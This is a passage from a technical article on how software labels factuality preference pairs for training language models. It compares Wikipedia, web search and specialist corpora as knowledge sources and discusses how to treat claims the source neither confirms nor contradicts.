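# Knowledge sources and unconfirmed claims in labelling factuality preference pairs

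## How an answer gets its factuality label

A factuality preference pair is training data for a language model. It consists of two answers the model wrote to the same prompt and a label that marks one as preferred because a reference text confirms a larger share of its claims. Developers train models on thousands of these pairs so that the models state fewer falsehoods. Software assigns the labels, mainly because human fact-checking is slow and expensive. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelance fact-checkers about $4 for each short machine-written biography in *FActScore*. The biographies averaged between 26 and 41 separate facts, depending on the model that wrote them.

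The software checks claims against a knowledge source, a body of text that its builder chooses, such as Wikipedia, web search results, or a specialist collection like PubMed, the index of medical papers. Every source omits many true facts, so the builder must also decide how to treat claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. That decision can determine which of two answers wins.

### From a prompt to a preference pair

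An early example of the method is an experiment by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. It used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Those models are now outdated, but *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) describes much the same sequence of steps for summaries of patient records, with evidence specific to each patient in place of Wikipedia.

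Tian and colleagues began by writing prompts about 355 well-known people ("Write a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft") and 200 common medical conditions ("What are the common symptoms of a stroke?"). Llama 1 wrote ten biographies of each person. For each condition, it answered six questions six times each. The sampling was random enough that the answers to one prompt differed in their facts as well as their wording.

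Next, a language model (here OpenAI's GPT-3.5) splits each answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. If an answer opens by calling Yo-Yo Ma a flutist born in Paris in 1951, the model produces separate claims about the instrument, the city and the year. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit because many mix supported and unsupported information, as Min and colleagues found for 40% of ChatGPT's sentences.

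Tian and colleagues left the next two steps, retrieval and judgement, to FActScore, a scorer built by Min and colleagues. In its original form, FActScore searches only the Wikipedia article about the subject. It splits the article into passages of up to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and retrieves the five that best match the claim. A second language model then checks the claim against those passages. Tian and colleagues used a small Llama model with extra training in fact-checking, which labelled each claim as either supported or not supported.

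The answer's score is its factual precision, the number of supported claims S divided by the number of all extracted claims N. An answer with 12 supported claims out of 16 scores 0.75. (Tian and colleagues also tried a score that needs no source at all, based on the model's own confidence in each claim.)

In the last step, Tian and colleagues paired every answer to a prompt with every other, marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and discarded ties. Ten biographies of each person make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set gave up to 13,320 pairs. The 150 conditions in the training set had six questions each, with 15 pairs per question, and gave up to 13,500 pairs.

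### What training does with a pair

The pairs go into direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. The older approach first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's probabilities directly. It minimises this loss:

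$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\Big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The prompt is x, the preferred answer is y_w and the rejected answer is y_l. The model in training is π_θ, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its frozen copy. The ratio ρ(y) measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The loss is averaged over all pairs, and it falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

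At the start of training, ρ is 1 for both answers, so the bracket after σ is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes 0.1 × log 4, about 0.14, and the loss drops to about 0.63.

The formula does not include the scores, so a pair that FActScore scored 0.80 and 0.79 counts as much as one it scored 0.90 and 0.20. How much a pair changes the model depends on how far the model's current probabilities disagree with the label. Rafailov and colleagues included this weighting because a cruder version without it could make the model degenerate. But if the label is wrong and the model already rates the better answer higher, the weighting gives that pair more influence in training.

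### What the training achieved, and on which subjects

Tian and colleagues compared their trained Llama 2 with Llama-2-chat, which Meta tuned for conversation. On biographies of people outside the training set, the share of erroneous claims was 25.2% for Llama-2-chat and 10.5% for the model trained on FActScore's labels, a reduction of 58%. On medical questions, it fell from 36.4% to 21.7%, a reduction of 40%. Writing less does not fully explain these reductions, since the trained model gave slightly fewer correct facts per biography than Llama-2-chat (17.1 against 19.0) but more per medical answer (12.5 against 9.6).

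The conference version of the paper, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024), has larger datasets of 463 people and 295 conditions, and gives the reductions as 53% and 50%. The 53% figure looks like a mistake, because the paper's results table shows the error rate for biographies falling from 22.6% to 12.0%, a reduction of 47%.

An "error" in all these figures is a claim that FActScore did not find supported in the Wikipedia article. Tian and colleagues checked the scorer against human ratings on 25 answers per model, and the human ratings rose about as much as the automatic ones. For Llama 1's biographies, the human ratings rose from 58% to 85% correct, and FActScore rose from 67% to 92%. But they gave each rater the title of the Wikipedia article to use, so the check is good evidence that the small Llama judge was not badly misreading the articles,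 but it doesn't measure how often true claims were missing from them.

The choice of prompts kept that problem small. FActScore needs an article to retrieve from, so Tian and colleagues used only people and conditions that have Wikipedia pages. They wrote that the approach may not carry over to "niche domains or less-structured tasks", where good reference documents are hard to find. Their results therefore cover only famous people and common illnesses. Later methods of the same general kind have a weaker record even on familiar topics. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five of them and could reproduce none in full.

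### Four reasons why a claim goes unconfirmed

Consider an invented botanist, Elin Torvald, who has a short Wikipedia article. A model writes:

> Elin Torvald was a Norwegian botanist born in 1921. She studied at the University of Oslo, taught at a school in Tromsø and catalogued the mosses of Svalbard. Her drawings are the loveliest in Arctic botany.

The text splits into seven claims. A two-way checker labels each one "supported" or "not supported", while a three-way checker labels it "supported", "refuted" (the evidence contradicts it) or "unresolved" (the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it).

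| Claim | The facts of the case | Two-way label | Three-way verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was Norwegian | In the article | supported | supported |
| She was a botanist | In the article | supported | supported |
| She studied at the University of Oslo | In the article | supported | supported |
| She was born in 1921 | False; the article has 1912 | not supported | refuted |
| She taught at a school in Tromsø | True, but only a local newspaper reported it | not supported | unresolved |
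| She catalogued the mosses of Svalbard | True and in the article, in a passage that retrieval missed | not supported | unresolved |
| Her drawings are the loveliest in Arctic botany | A matter of taste | not supported | none; it should not be in the count |

The answer scores 3 out of 7, or 43%, although five of its six checkable claims are true. Suppose a second sample reads: "Elin Torvald, born in 1921, was a Norwegian botanist who studied at the University of Oslo." It scores 3 out of 4 and becomes the preferred answer in the pair. It repeats the first answer's only factual error and leaves out two true facts, and DPO will make answers like it more likely.

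All four kinds of failure occur in real data. One biography that Min and colleagues examined contained a plain falsehood. It dated the fighter Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to November 2023, whereas Wikipedia dates it to November 2020.

Min and colleagues also looked for true claims that Wikipedia lacks. They took 30 claims about rarely mentioned people, none of them supported by Wikipedia, and searched the rest of the web. They confirmed three, including the publication of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which they found on Google Books. They took this as a sign that Wikipedia's coverage is good. However, 30 claims is a small sample, and some of the other 27 may be true even though the search did not confirm them.

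In the third failure, the source holds the answer but the checker misses it. The checker may search the wrong place. The Wikipedia article on the newspaper *Românul* lists Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but the article on Arbore does not mention this, so a checker confined to his article cannot confirm that he worked there. The judge can also fail when it has the right passage. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims through a fact-checker built on a 9-billion-parameter model. The study first used evidence collections so small that almost any search would succeed. The checker still returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, and in 33 of those cases the judge had the complete evidence. The judge abstained in 15 of the 33. In the other 18 it gave a definite verdict, but the system's consistency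 rules cancelled it. For example, the judge correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field, and the rules changed the verdict to "not enough information" because of the contradiction.

When Pavlíček and colleagues switched to full-size collections, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by a further 17 to 29 points. Their claims came from fact-checking benchmarks rather than a model's long answers, so the exact rates may not transfer to preference labelling. But Amatya and colleagues found something similar in long answers. Two of them labelled 300 extracted claims by hand, using web search results, without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where the two agreed with each other, their labels matched 97% of the checker's acceptances but only 65% of its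 rejections. A "not supported" label is therefore much less trustworthy than a "supported" one, even when the question is only whether the retrieved text supports the claim.

The fourth kind is a statement that can't be checked, such as an opinion, a piece of advice or a line of fiction. For example, one search-assisted biography in Min and colleagues' data copied a newspaper critic's prediction that an actor's achievements would prove as heroic as those of his characters, a claim no encyclopedia could settle.

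Min and colleagues sorted 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, a model with web search, by kind. For 13 of them, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. They classed another seven as page-level contradictions, often because Wikipedia didn't mention something it should have if it were true. Five were subjective, and the last five were annotation mistakes and oddities. Treating an omission as evidence against a claim is reasonable for an actress's part in *Cleopatra*, which two articles would normally mention. The evidence is much weaker for another of their examples, an actor's gifts to charity.

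In other data, few claims are contradicted outright. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory and checked them against Wikipedia with three verdicts. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of claims were supported, 30.5% unresolved and 1.2% refuted. A two-way checker would have labelled almost 32% "not supported", though Wikipedia contradicts fewer than one in twenty-five of those claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found much the same when people compared 320 claims with Google results. Of these, 176 were supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, they afterwards merged the last two groups into one "unsupported" label. This is a sensible simplification for a benchmark, but in a training set it means that most of the claims penalised as wrong have not been shown to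 be wrong.

Some unresolved claims are false. A model that invents a teaching post for Elin Torvald gets the same "unresolved" verdict as a model that reports a real one, because the article mentions neither. The verdict also doesn't show whether the source lacks the information or retrieval failed to find it. Having three verdicts is still useful because it separates claims that the source contradicts from claims for which no evidence was found.

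### Unresolved claims and uncheckable statements

Researchers use "unverifiable" in two senses. Saeed and Razniewski use it for claims on which the evidence is insufficient, while Song and colleagues use it for opinions, advice and stories. A labeller can tell the two apart by asking whether a better source could settle the matter. A newspaper archive could settle where Elin Torvald taught, so that claim is unresolved, but which of her drawings is best is a matter of opinion that no source could settle.

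Uncheckable statements are best filtered out when the software extracts the claims. Song and colleagues instruct their extractor to take only statements that describe an event or a state in the real world. On GPT-4's answers, it found about two claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 per sentence in short stories, roughly as hoped. But the filter misses some uncheckable statements. Amatya and colleagues used the same tool, and both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 claims in their audit were not claims at all. In one biography of a singer, the extractor had turned bare song titles into claims, and the checker had marked them as supported.

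Some statements are too vague to check. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that a systematic review on nicotine appeared in a certain journal in 2019. The claim doesn't say which review, and they count it as inconclusive. If the answer had identified the review, a more precise extraction might have made the claim checkable.

### The two decisions

After removing the uncheckable statements, the builder of a labelled set chooses a knowledge source and decides how to treat unresolved claims. The source determines how many true claims even a perfect checker could confirm. Unresolved claims can count as false, count as neutral, or be left out of the score. Tian and colleagues used the subject's Wikipedia article and, by adopting FActScore's two-way label, counted every unresolved claim as false.

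## Choosing between Wikipedia and web search

The choice of source can reverse a preference pair. In the example of Elin Torvald, the invented botanist, the first answer makes six claims and the second makes four, if the opinion about her drawings is left out. A checker that reads only her Wikipedia article supports three claims in each, so the second answer wins by 75% to 50%. If the checker can search the web and finds the local newspaper's report on her teaching and a page about the mosses of Svalbard, it supports five of the first answer's claims. It still supports only three of the second answer's claims, because the birth year is wrong, so the first answer wins by 83% to 75% and DPO would push the model in the opposite direction.

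### One article or all of Wikipedia

FActScore checks a biography against the subject's Wikipedia article, using a copy of Wikipedia from April 2023. Min and colleagues defined factual precision relative to a source that readers trust, rather than as truth in general, partly because sources often conflict. This definition works only if the source doesn't contradict itself, and they judged that Wikipedia mostly meets this condition for biographies.

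Their data support that judgement. Two fact-checkers independently labelled a tenth of the biographies and agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on which model had written them. Inconsistencies within Wikipedia explained only 5% of the disagreements. In one case, the text of Tim Fischer's article gives 2009 as the start of his term as Australia's ambassador to the Holy See, while a table gives 2008. Using a fixed article also settles which Tim Fischer a claim is about, and a stored copy gives the same text on every run.

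The drawback is that Wikipedia often records a fact somewhere other than the subject's article. The human fact-checkers were told to follow links to other articles, but the software reads a single page. Even on that page it can miss the relevant passage. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from a version of FActScore that used ChatGPT as the judge. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages held no direct evidence either way. In another 17%, the right passage was present, but other passages led to the wrong verdict. Only one of the 30 came from misreading the right passage. Some of the retrieval failures are hard to avoid, since a checker may have to read the whole page to establish that an actor did not appear in a particular film.

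Looking up an article also requires a title. A biography prompt supplies one, but most questions don't. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model for the share of claims in its written reasoning that Wikipedia supports. To find titles when preparing the training data, Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the entities named in each question, then matched them against a November 2023 copy of Wikipedia. During training, a smaller model compared each claim with the most relevant retrieved text.

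The method fails without that preparation. When Amatya and colleagues trained a model with the KnowRL reward on free-form prompts, the reward's factuality component gave no useful signal, partly because it looks up Wikipedia pages by title and questions don't have their own pages. For example, no article is titled "Who catalogued the mosses of Svalbard?", and extracting the word "Svalbard" leads to an article about the archipelago, which may not mention Elin Torvald. A labeller that used this lookup for preference pairs could give every answer to the question a score of zero, leaving only ties.

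*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) searches all of Wikipedia, so it does not need an article title. For each claim, GPT-3.5 writes a search query, and a retriever returns the three best matches from 33 million Wikipedia passages. The model can then write a second query based on the first results. This kind of checker can use the article on *Românul* to confirm that Zamfir Arbore worked there. However, it no longer has a fixed page that identifies which of two people with the same name is meant.

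Huang and Chen chose Wikipedia over Google because it was cheaper and gave them full control over the search, though they acknowledged that Google covers more. They also noted that a "supported" label in their data means supported by Wikipedia, which is narrower than true. Their copy dated from December 2021, almost three years before they published, so claims about later events were unlikely to be supported. Any stored copy has this problem to some degree, and it matters most for prompts about living people and current affairs.

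### How web checkers search

Huang and Chen modelled their checker on SAFE, a system that Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024 and that searches Google. SAFE first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. For example, "She taught there" would become "Elin Torvald taught at a school in Tromsø". SAFE then searches for evidence and judges the claim against the results. In Huang and Chen's version, the language model has access to its earlier queries and their results when it writes the next query, so it can write a better one after a failed search.

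VeriScore, the checker that Song and colleagues built, has a simpler procedure. It searches Google once, using the claim itself as the query, and takes up to ten results. It keeps each result's title, link and snippet (the short extract shown under the link) but does not open the pages. A claim that refers to someone only as "she" would make a useless query, so VeriScore's extractor reads the surrounding sentences and writes the full name into the claim from the start. This makes a separate rewriting step unnecessary.

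Song and colleagues asked annotators which of the ten search results supported or contradicted each claim in their sample of 320. The first result did so for 35.6% of claims, and each of the first five did for more than 30%. The figure was 27% to 29% for the sixth to ninth results and dropped sharply only for the tenth, to 13.3%. A labeller who kept only the top three would discard many relevant results. Some of the lower results may merely repeat the higher ones, though, and the percentages don't measure how often a lower result settled a claim that the others had left unsettled.

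Relying on snippets is a more serious limit. Song and colleagues examined 80 claims from GPT-4o's answers, half of which VeriScore had marked as supported. The supported claims read like sentences from an encyclopedia, and a snippet usually said the same thing in similar words. For the unsupported claims, the snippets left out part of the claim or didn't connect its parts, but none gave direct evidence against it. One claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and no snippet mentioned both the period and the stuffed tigers. Another was that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge, which a checker could judge only by drawing on many documents. Song and colleagues concluded that such an unsupported verdict gives little indication of whether the model made the claim up.

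Claims that need this sort of evidence are more common outside biographies. The claims that Min and colleagues extracted from biographies averaged seven words, while those that Song and colleagues extracted from GPT-4's explanations of everyday questions averaged twelve and often couldn't be shortened without losing the point. For example, a sentence saying that a championship victory "solidified" a fighter's reputation makes a causal claim, and a checker doesn't establish it by confirming the victory and the reputation separately.

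Searching the web also costs more, because each claim needs at least one paid query. The biography experiment by Tian and colleagues used ten answers for each of 296 people in its training set. At 26 claims per answer, the low end of what Min and colleagues found, checking those answers with VeriScore's procedure would take about 77,000 Google queries. A local copy of Wikipedia has no charge per query, but in either case the labeller has to pay for the language model that judges the claims.

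### Faults of web evidence

The most obvious objection to open web search is that some pages are wrong. Saeed and Razniewski avoided it partly because Google's results include many low-quality pages, but they did not measure how often such pages mislead a checker. Min and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They found that PerplexityAI cited web pages in 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a citation did not indicate that Wikipedia would support the sentence. However, PerplexityAI was writing answers rather than checking them, and some of its errors may have come from misreading good pages.

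Outright conflict between pages seems surprisingly rare. In the sample of 320 claims, Song and colleagues found only seven for which some results supported the claim and others contradicted it. This is reassuring, but the number is low partly because ten snippets of a sentence or two each contain little that could conflict.

Namesakes cause a different kind of error, in which the page is accurate but describes someone else. One machine-written biography of John Estes in Min and colleagues' data was about William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. They found sentences unrelated to the person in the prompt in 24.7% of PerplexityAI's biographies, compared with 0.5% for InstructGPT and 1.3% for ChatGPT, neither of which used a search engine. Not all of this was due to shared names, but it shows how much irrelevant text a search for a person can bring in.

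A checker can make the same mistake. Suppose the web also has a page about a skier called Elin Torvald who was born in 1921. A careless checker would accept the botanist's wrong birth year because of that page. The first answer would score six out of six and the second four out of four, and the labeller would discard the pair as a tie.

Copied text makes evidence look stronger than it is. Ten results that all repeat one encyclopedia entry amount to a single source, and an error in the entry will appear in all ten. Copies can also be less reliable than the original. Saeed and Razniewski compared Wikipedia's articles on 1,000 of its most edited subjects with those in Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, and with articles gpt-5-mini wrote from memory. Grokipedia's vocabulary overlapped more with Wikipedia's (0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.26 for gpt-5-mini),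 but Wikipedia also contradicted more of its claims (1.8%, against 0.8%). The difference in contradicted claims is small in absolute terms, but it means that text can sound like Wikipedia without being as reliable.

Web search also carries a risk of circularity. Saeed and Razniewski have released about 1.3 million machine-written articles, and other projects are adding more. If a search engine returns one of these articles, a labeller may use one model's fabrication to confirm another's.

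Finally, search results change over time. Saeed and Razniewski ran their checks between January and March 2026 and warned that claims they found no evidence for might later be supported or refuted. This effect is hard to isolate. Amatya and colleagues used web search to score the same model twice on 64 prompts, and the results differed by 1.5 points on a 100-point measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims. They were trying to detect an improvement of only 2.7 points, so they then scored both models in a single session. Changes in search results may explain part of the 1.5-point difference, but so may variation in the output of the language models involved. In another of their tests, VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims from the same answer less than half of the time.

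For someone labelling preference pairs, this means checking all the answers to a prompt at about the same time. If the checker scores one answer in March and the other in June, the label may depend on what people published in between. Saving the search results with the labels also lets the labeller find out later why an answer won.

### A curated list of websites

Saeed and Razniewski chose an option between Wikipedia and the open web. They scored 133 websites for quality from 0 to 100, giving *Encyclopaedia Britannica* 100, the Library of Congress 97, Reuters 94 and the health site WebMD 72. The software opens pages only from sites that score at least 60. It blocks Wikipedia and its copies to keep this second source independent of the first. It also blocks social media, online shops and the AI search engine Perplexity.

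Sites that are not on the list can still pass the threshold, because they get a default score of 35 for most addresses but 70 for any that end in .edu, .gov or .org. Anyone can register a .org address, so an unknown advocacy group's website passes with almost the same score as WebMD, while a careful local newspaper with a .com address fails. A labeller who copies this design should probably drop the default for .org.

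The search also differs from VeriScore's. The software searches once for each subject, using only the subject's name, and reads up to three whole pages. If a page blocks access, it uses the snippet instead. Saeed and Razniewski left the model's claims out of the query so that the article could not influence its own evidence. This is sensible, because searching for a false claim in full is more likely to find pages that repeat it. But three general pages about a person may well omit the detail in question, which a search for the claim would target directly. Searching only for a name can also return pages about other people who share it.

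On famous subjects, the curated websites supported fewer claims than Wikipedia did. Saeed and Razniewski checked claims from gpt-5-mini's articles on the 1,000 most edited subjects against both sources. Wikipedia supported 86.0% of them and the curated websites 76.3%. For Grokipedia's articles, the figures were 79.1% and 73.4%. gpt-5-mini therefore scored higher than Grokipedia with either source, but its lead was 6.9 points with Wikipedia and only 2.9 with the curated websites. Three good web pages evidently support fewer claims than a long article that thousands of people have edited. The curated websites do better on subjects that have a short Wikipedia article or none. In a random sample of the subjects that gpt-5-mini chose to write about, they gave usable evidence for 78%, and Wikipedia for 57%.

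### The same claims checked against both sources

Amatya and colleagues made the most direct comparison of Wikipedia with open web search. They had already used VeriScore and web search to check biographies written by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by five versions of it they had trained with different factuality methods. They then had the same judge check the same claims against passages from the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results. The comparison covers 489 people who have an article and about whom every version wrote an answer.

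The untrained model's precision fell from 0.351 with web search to 0.140 with Wikipedia. Precision also fell by about twenty points for the trained versions that write at length. Web search supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported, but Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search supported. The verdict was the same with both sources for 73% of the untrained model's claims.

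From these totals it is possible to work out roughly what happened to the 27.6 claims in an average biography by the untrained model:

| | Web search supports | Web search does not support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia supports | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Wikipedia does not support | 7.0 | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Total | 12.0 | 15.6 | 27.6 |

(The precision of 0.351 is lower than 12.0 divided by 27.6 because it is an average over biographies in which each one counts equally, however many claims it makes.)

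The two checkers agree on 73% of claims, and in three quarters of those cases neither source supports the claim. Two checkers that assigned "supported" labels at random, at the same rates as these two, would agree on about 54%. The seven claims that only the web supports should concern a labeller most. They make up a quarter of the biography, and a labeller who uses Wikipedia and counts unresolved claims as false would penalise the model for all of them.

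Wikipedia supported fewer claims than web search, and using it also changed the order of the models. The change in order matters more for preference pairs, because a pair depends only on which answer scores higher. With web search, two of the trained versions had slightly lower precision than the untrained model. These were FLAME (0.338), which applies DPO to pairs ranked by factual precision, and FactGRPO (0.342), an online reinforcement learning method from Xilun Chen and colleagues. With Wikipedia, both scored higher than the untrained model, and for FactGRPO the difference was statistically significant. KnowRL was significantly worse than the untrained model with either source.

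Amatya and colleagues compared averages for whole models and did not count how many individual pairs would flip. Individual pairs are probably less stable than these averages, because each pair depends on two answers with a few dozen claims in total, while each model's average draws on 489 biographies.

### How far to trust the comparison

The human audit in the same study gives partial evidence about which source was closer to the truth. It confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances on web evidence and 65% of its rejections. Those rates cover only the 78% of web verdicts on which the two annotators agreed with each other. For biographies, the annotators also judged each claim against up to ten passages from the subject's Wikipedia article.

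The 97% figure suggests that few accepted claims relied on evidence about a namesake. The annotators had to disregard evidence about a different person of the same name, so they would have marked such mix-ups as errors, and they found few errors of any kind among the accepted claims. The figure doesn't show that the web pages were correct, because the annotators had to judge only by the evidence provided, without using their own knowledge or searching further.

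The 65% suggests that VeriScore rejects too many claims even when the supporting evidence is there. As a rough illustration, applying both rates to the untrained model's average biography would raise the number of claims with web support from 12 to about 17. The audit wasn't designed for this calculation, since it drew on several models and left out claims the annotators disagreed on. But Amatya and colleagues also concluded that VeriScore's precision is, if anything, too low.

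The checker was less reliable with Wikipedia. The annotators confirmed only 76% of its acceptances and 78% of its rejections, so nearly a quarter of its "supported" labels were wrong by the standard of the passages the annotators saw. In this experiment, "supported" labels based on Wikipedia were less trustworthy than those based on web search, even though Wikipedia is the more trustworthy text.

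The way the experiment searched Wikipedia may explain some of this. It cut each article into windows of 25 words and ranked them with BM25, a standard formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. A window of 25 words is about one sentence, and a sentence like "She taught there until 1947" contains neither Elin Torvald's name nor the town, so a keyword search for her teaching post in Tromsø could easily miss it. Keyword search alone is probably not the main problem, because Min and colleagues compared BM25 with two neural retrievers on FActScore's much longer passages and found almost no difference. But keyword search works poorly with short windows, so some of the seven claims that only the web supported may also be in the Wikipedia article.

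The comparison has other limits. It includes only biographies, because the other test prompts had no reference article. It used a 2023 copy of Wikipedia but current web results. It also confined the checker to one article, so it provides little evidence about searching the whole encyclopedia.

Evidence on that last design is more favourable to Wikipedia. Huang and Chen compared their checker, which searches all of Wikipedia, with SAFE, which uses Google. The two checkers' counts per answer had a correlation of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. Huang and Chen took this to mean that changing the source made very little difference. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because longer answers contain more claims of every kind, which raises both checkers' counts. The correlation would also be high if Wikipedia supported half as many claims as Google in every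 answer.

But Amatya and colleagues got similar results with the two sources when they compared FactAlign's published model with the model it started from. The trained model was ahead by 2.7 points with web search and by 3.1 points with a rebuilt version of Huang and Chen's Wikipedia index. These prompts covered a wide range of topics, whereas the biographies included many people who rarely appear in print. Both findings make sense if Wikipedia is adequate for mainstream topics when the checker can search all of it, but a poor source for the details of obscure people's lives.

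### What speaks for each source when labelling

Wikipedia is the better starting point for prompts about well-known people and topics. Its articles are long enough to settle most claims, as the 86% on heavily edited subjects suggests, and a stored copy lets other people reproduce the labels. For biography prompts, a labeller can use the subject's own article, which avoids confusion with namesakes. For questions and open-ended requests, searching the whole encyclopedia is better than looking up a title. In either case, passages should be long enough to show whom a pronoun such as "she" refers to.

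Web search is better when answers contain many details that an encyclopedia would leave out, or when the prompts concern recent events. The audit found that web search's acceptances reliably reflect the evidence. Its rejections are much less reliable, and opening the pages instead of relying on snippets would probably confirm some of the rejected claims. If unreliable pages are a concern, a curated list removes many of them but reduces coverage somewhat.

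Checking Wikipedia first and sending only the remaining claims to the web would save few web searches in the biographies that Amatya and colleagues checked. Wikipedia supported 5.5 of 27.6 claims, so the labeller would still need to search the web for the other 22, a reduction of 20%. The saving should be larger for famous subjects. Combining the two would also bring in the Wikipedia checker's mistaken acceptances, which were far more common than the web checker's. Whichever method a labeller chooses, both answers in a pair need to go through it in full, because an answer that gets a second search has a better chance of winning than one that doesn't.

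## Choosing a corpus for specialist subjects

Anyone labelling answers on medicine, law or science can check claims against a domain corpus, which is a collection limited to one field, such as PubMed or a set of court rulings. This helps with specialist claims, such as whether part of the protein TMEM27 is cleaved in human beta cells, the cells that make insulin. Wikipedia and search snippets are unlikely to cover that. A domain corpus is worth using if labellers can settle more claims with it than with a general source, and if its passages lead them to correct verdicts.

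### How many expert claims a general source can settle

Stammbach, Zhang and Ash (2022), in *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking*, kept one fact-checker fixed and changed only its source. The checker retrieves documents, picks the five sentences that look most like evidence and returns one of three verdicts. Its sources included the opening summaries of 5.4 million Wikipedia articles, about 77 million scientific abstracts and Google's search snippets. Their published counts show how often the checker left a claim unresolved even though the claim had a known answer:

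| Claims | Wikipedia summaries | Scientific abstracts | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact: written by experts from biomedical papers | 87% | 33% | 51% |
| FEVER: written from Wikipedia sentences | 21% | 72% | 21% |
| Claims based on search-engine queries | 58% | 74% | 20% |

Wikipedia summaries left 87% of SciFact's scientific claims unresolved, while scientific abstracts left 33%. That gap is too large to ignore, even though full Wikipedia articles would settle more claims than summaries do and SciFact favours the abstracts because its claims come from papers of the same kind. Wikipedia did better on biographies, where Amatya and colleagues found that it supported two fifths of the claims that the web supported. Outside their own field, the abstracts did as badly as Wikipedia did on science.

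A domain corpus can still lack evidence for many claims. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) collected 300 answers that verified doctors had posted on Reddit. They had a language model explain unclear terms and add sympathy without changing the advice, then checked the claims in the rewritten answers. The doctors' original replies supported 93% of the claims, while passages from PubMed, medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work, supported only 63%. When the checker wrongly rejected a true claim, the main reason was a lack of relevant passages. The 30-point gap somewhat overstates the problem, because a doctor's reply can also support a statement like "I spoke with your doctor", which no corpus could confirm.

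For some claims, the right kind of study doesn't exist. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, gave clinical experts health claims from Reddit, each with ten abstracts of randomised trials. In the last round, five experts judged the same five claims, and in 20 of the 25 judgments they found no relevant abstract, even though software had already filtered out claims it classed as untestable by trials. Five claims is a tiny sample, but the reasons for the missing trials apply widely. Some claims involve no treatment that a trial could test. It would be unethical to run a trial that makes people smoke. Other trials would be impractical or of little use to medicine, such as one on how grapefruit affects a particular epilepsy drug. A corpus of trials alone would leave many well-established facts unresolved, so a medical labeller also needs observational studies,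 drug references and clinical guidelines.

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, took test sets that list the evidence for each claim and checked whether a medical corpus of 30.3 million passages contained the listed titles. It contained 90% of the titles for SciFact, but only 42% for HealthVer, a set of health claims from search results, and 14% for CovidFact, whose evidence came from the public web. These figures probably understate coverage, since a fact can appear under more than one title. Still, even a very large medical corpus may lack the documents needed to settle popular health claims.

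Poor search can make a corpus seem to lack evidence that it contains. Huang, Dai and colleagues kept the corpus and the judge the same but replaced MedCPT, a widely used medical search model, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general-purpose one. The share of claims with no evidence fell from 26% to 8%, and the share judged "supported" rose by most of that difference. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) reports a similar problem in a checker for spoken legal and clinical claims. The checker wrongly answered "not covered" for 23 claims, and the search had missed the evidence for 13 of them. A labeller should therefore try a second search method before replacing a corpus that leaves too many claims unresolved.

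### PubMed, Wikipedia and Google on health claims

*Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (Vladika and Matthes, 2024) gives the fullest comparison of verdicts. It uses four sets of claims: SciFact and PubMedQA, which come from biomedical papers; HealthFC, from ordinary people's health questions; and CoVert, from tweets about what causes or cures disease.

Vladika and Matthes used 20.6 million PubMed abstracts, 6.6 million Wikipedia articles and Google as sources. For PubMed and Wikipedia, the checker retrieved ten documents and selected the ten sentences closest in meaning to the claim. For Google, it used the top ten snippets. DeBERTa-v3, a language model trained to predict whether one text follows from another, then classified the evidence as supporting or refuting the claim. They did not train any part of the pipeline on the four datasets, so the results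 show how it performs on unfamiliar claims.

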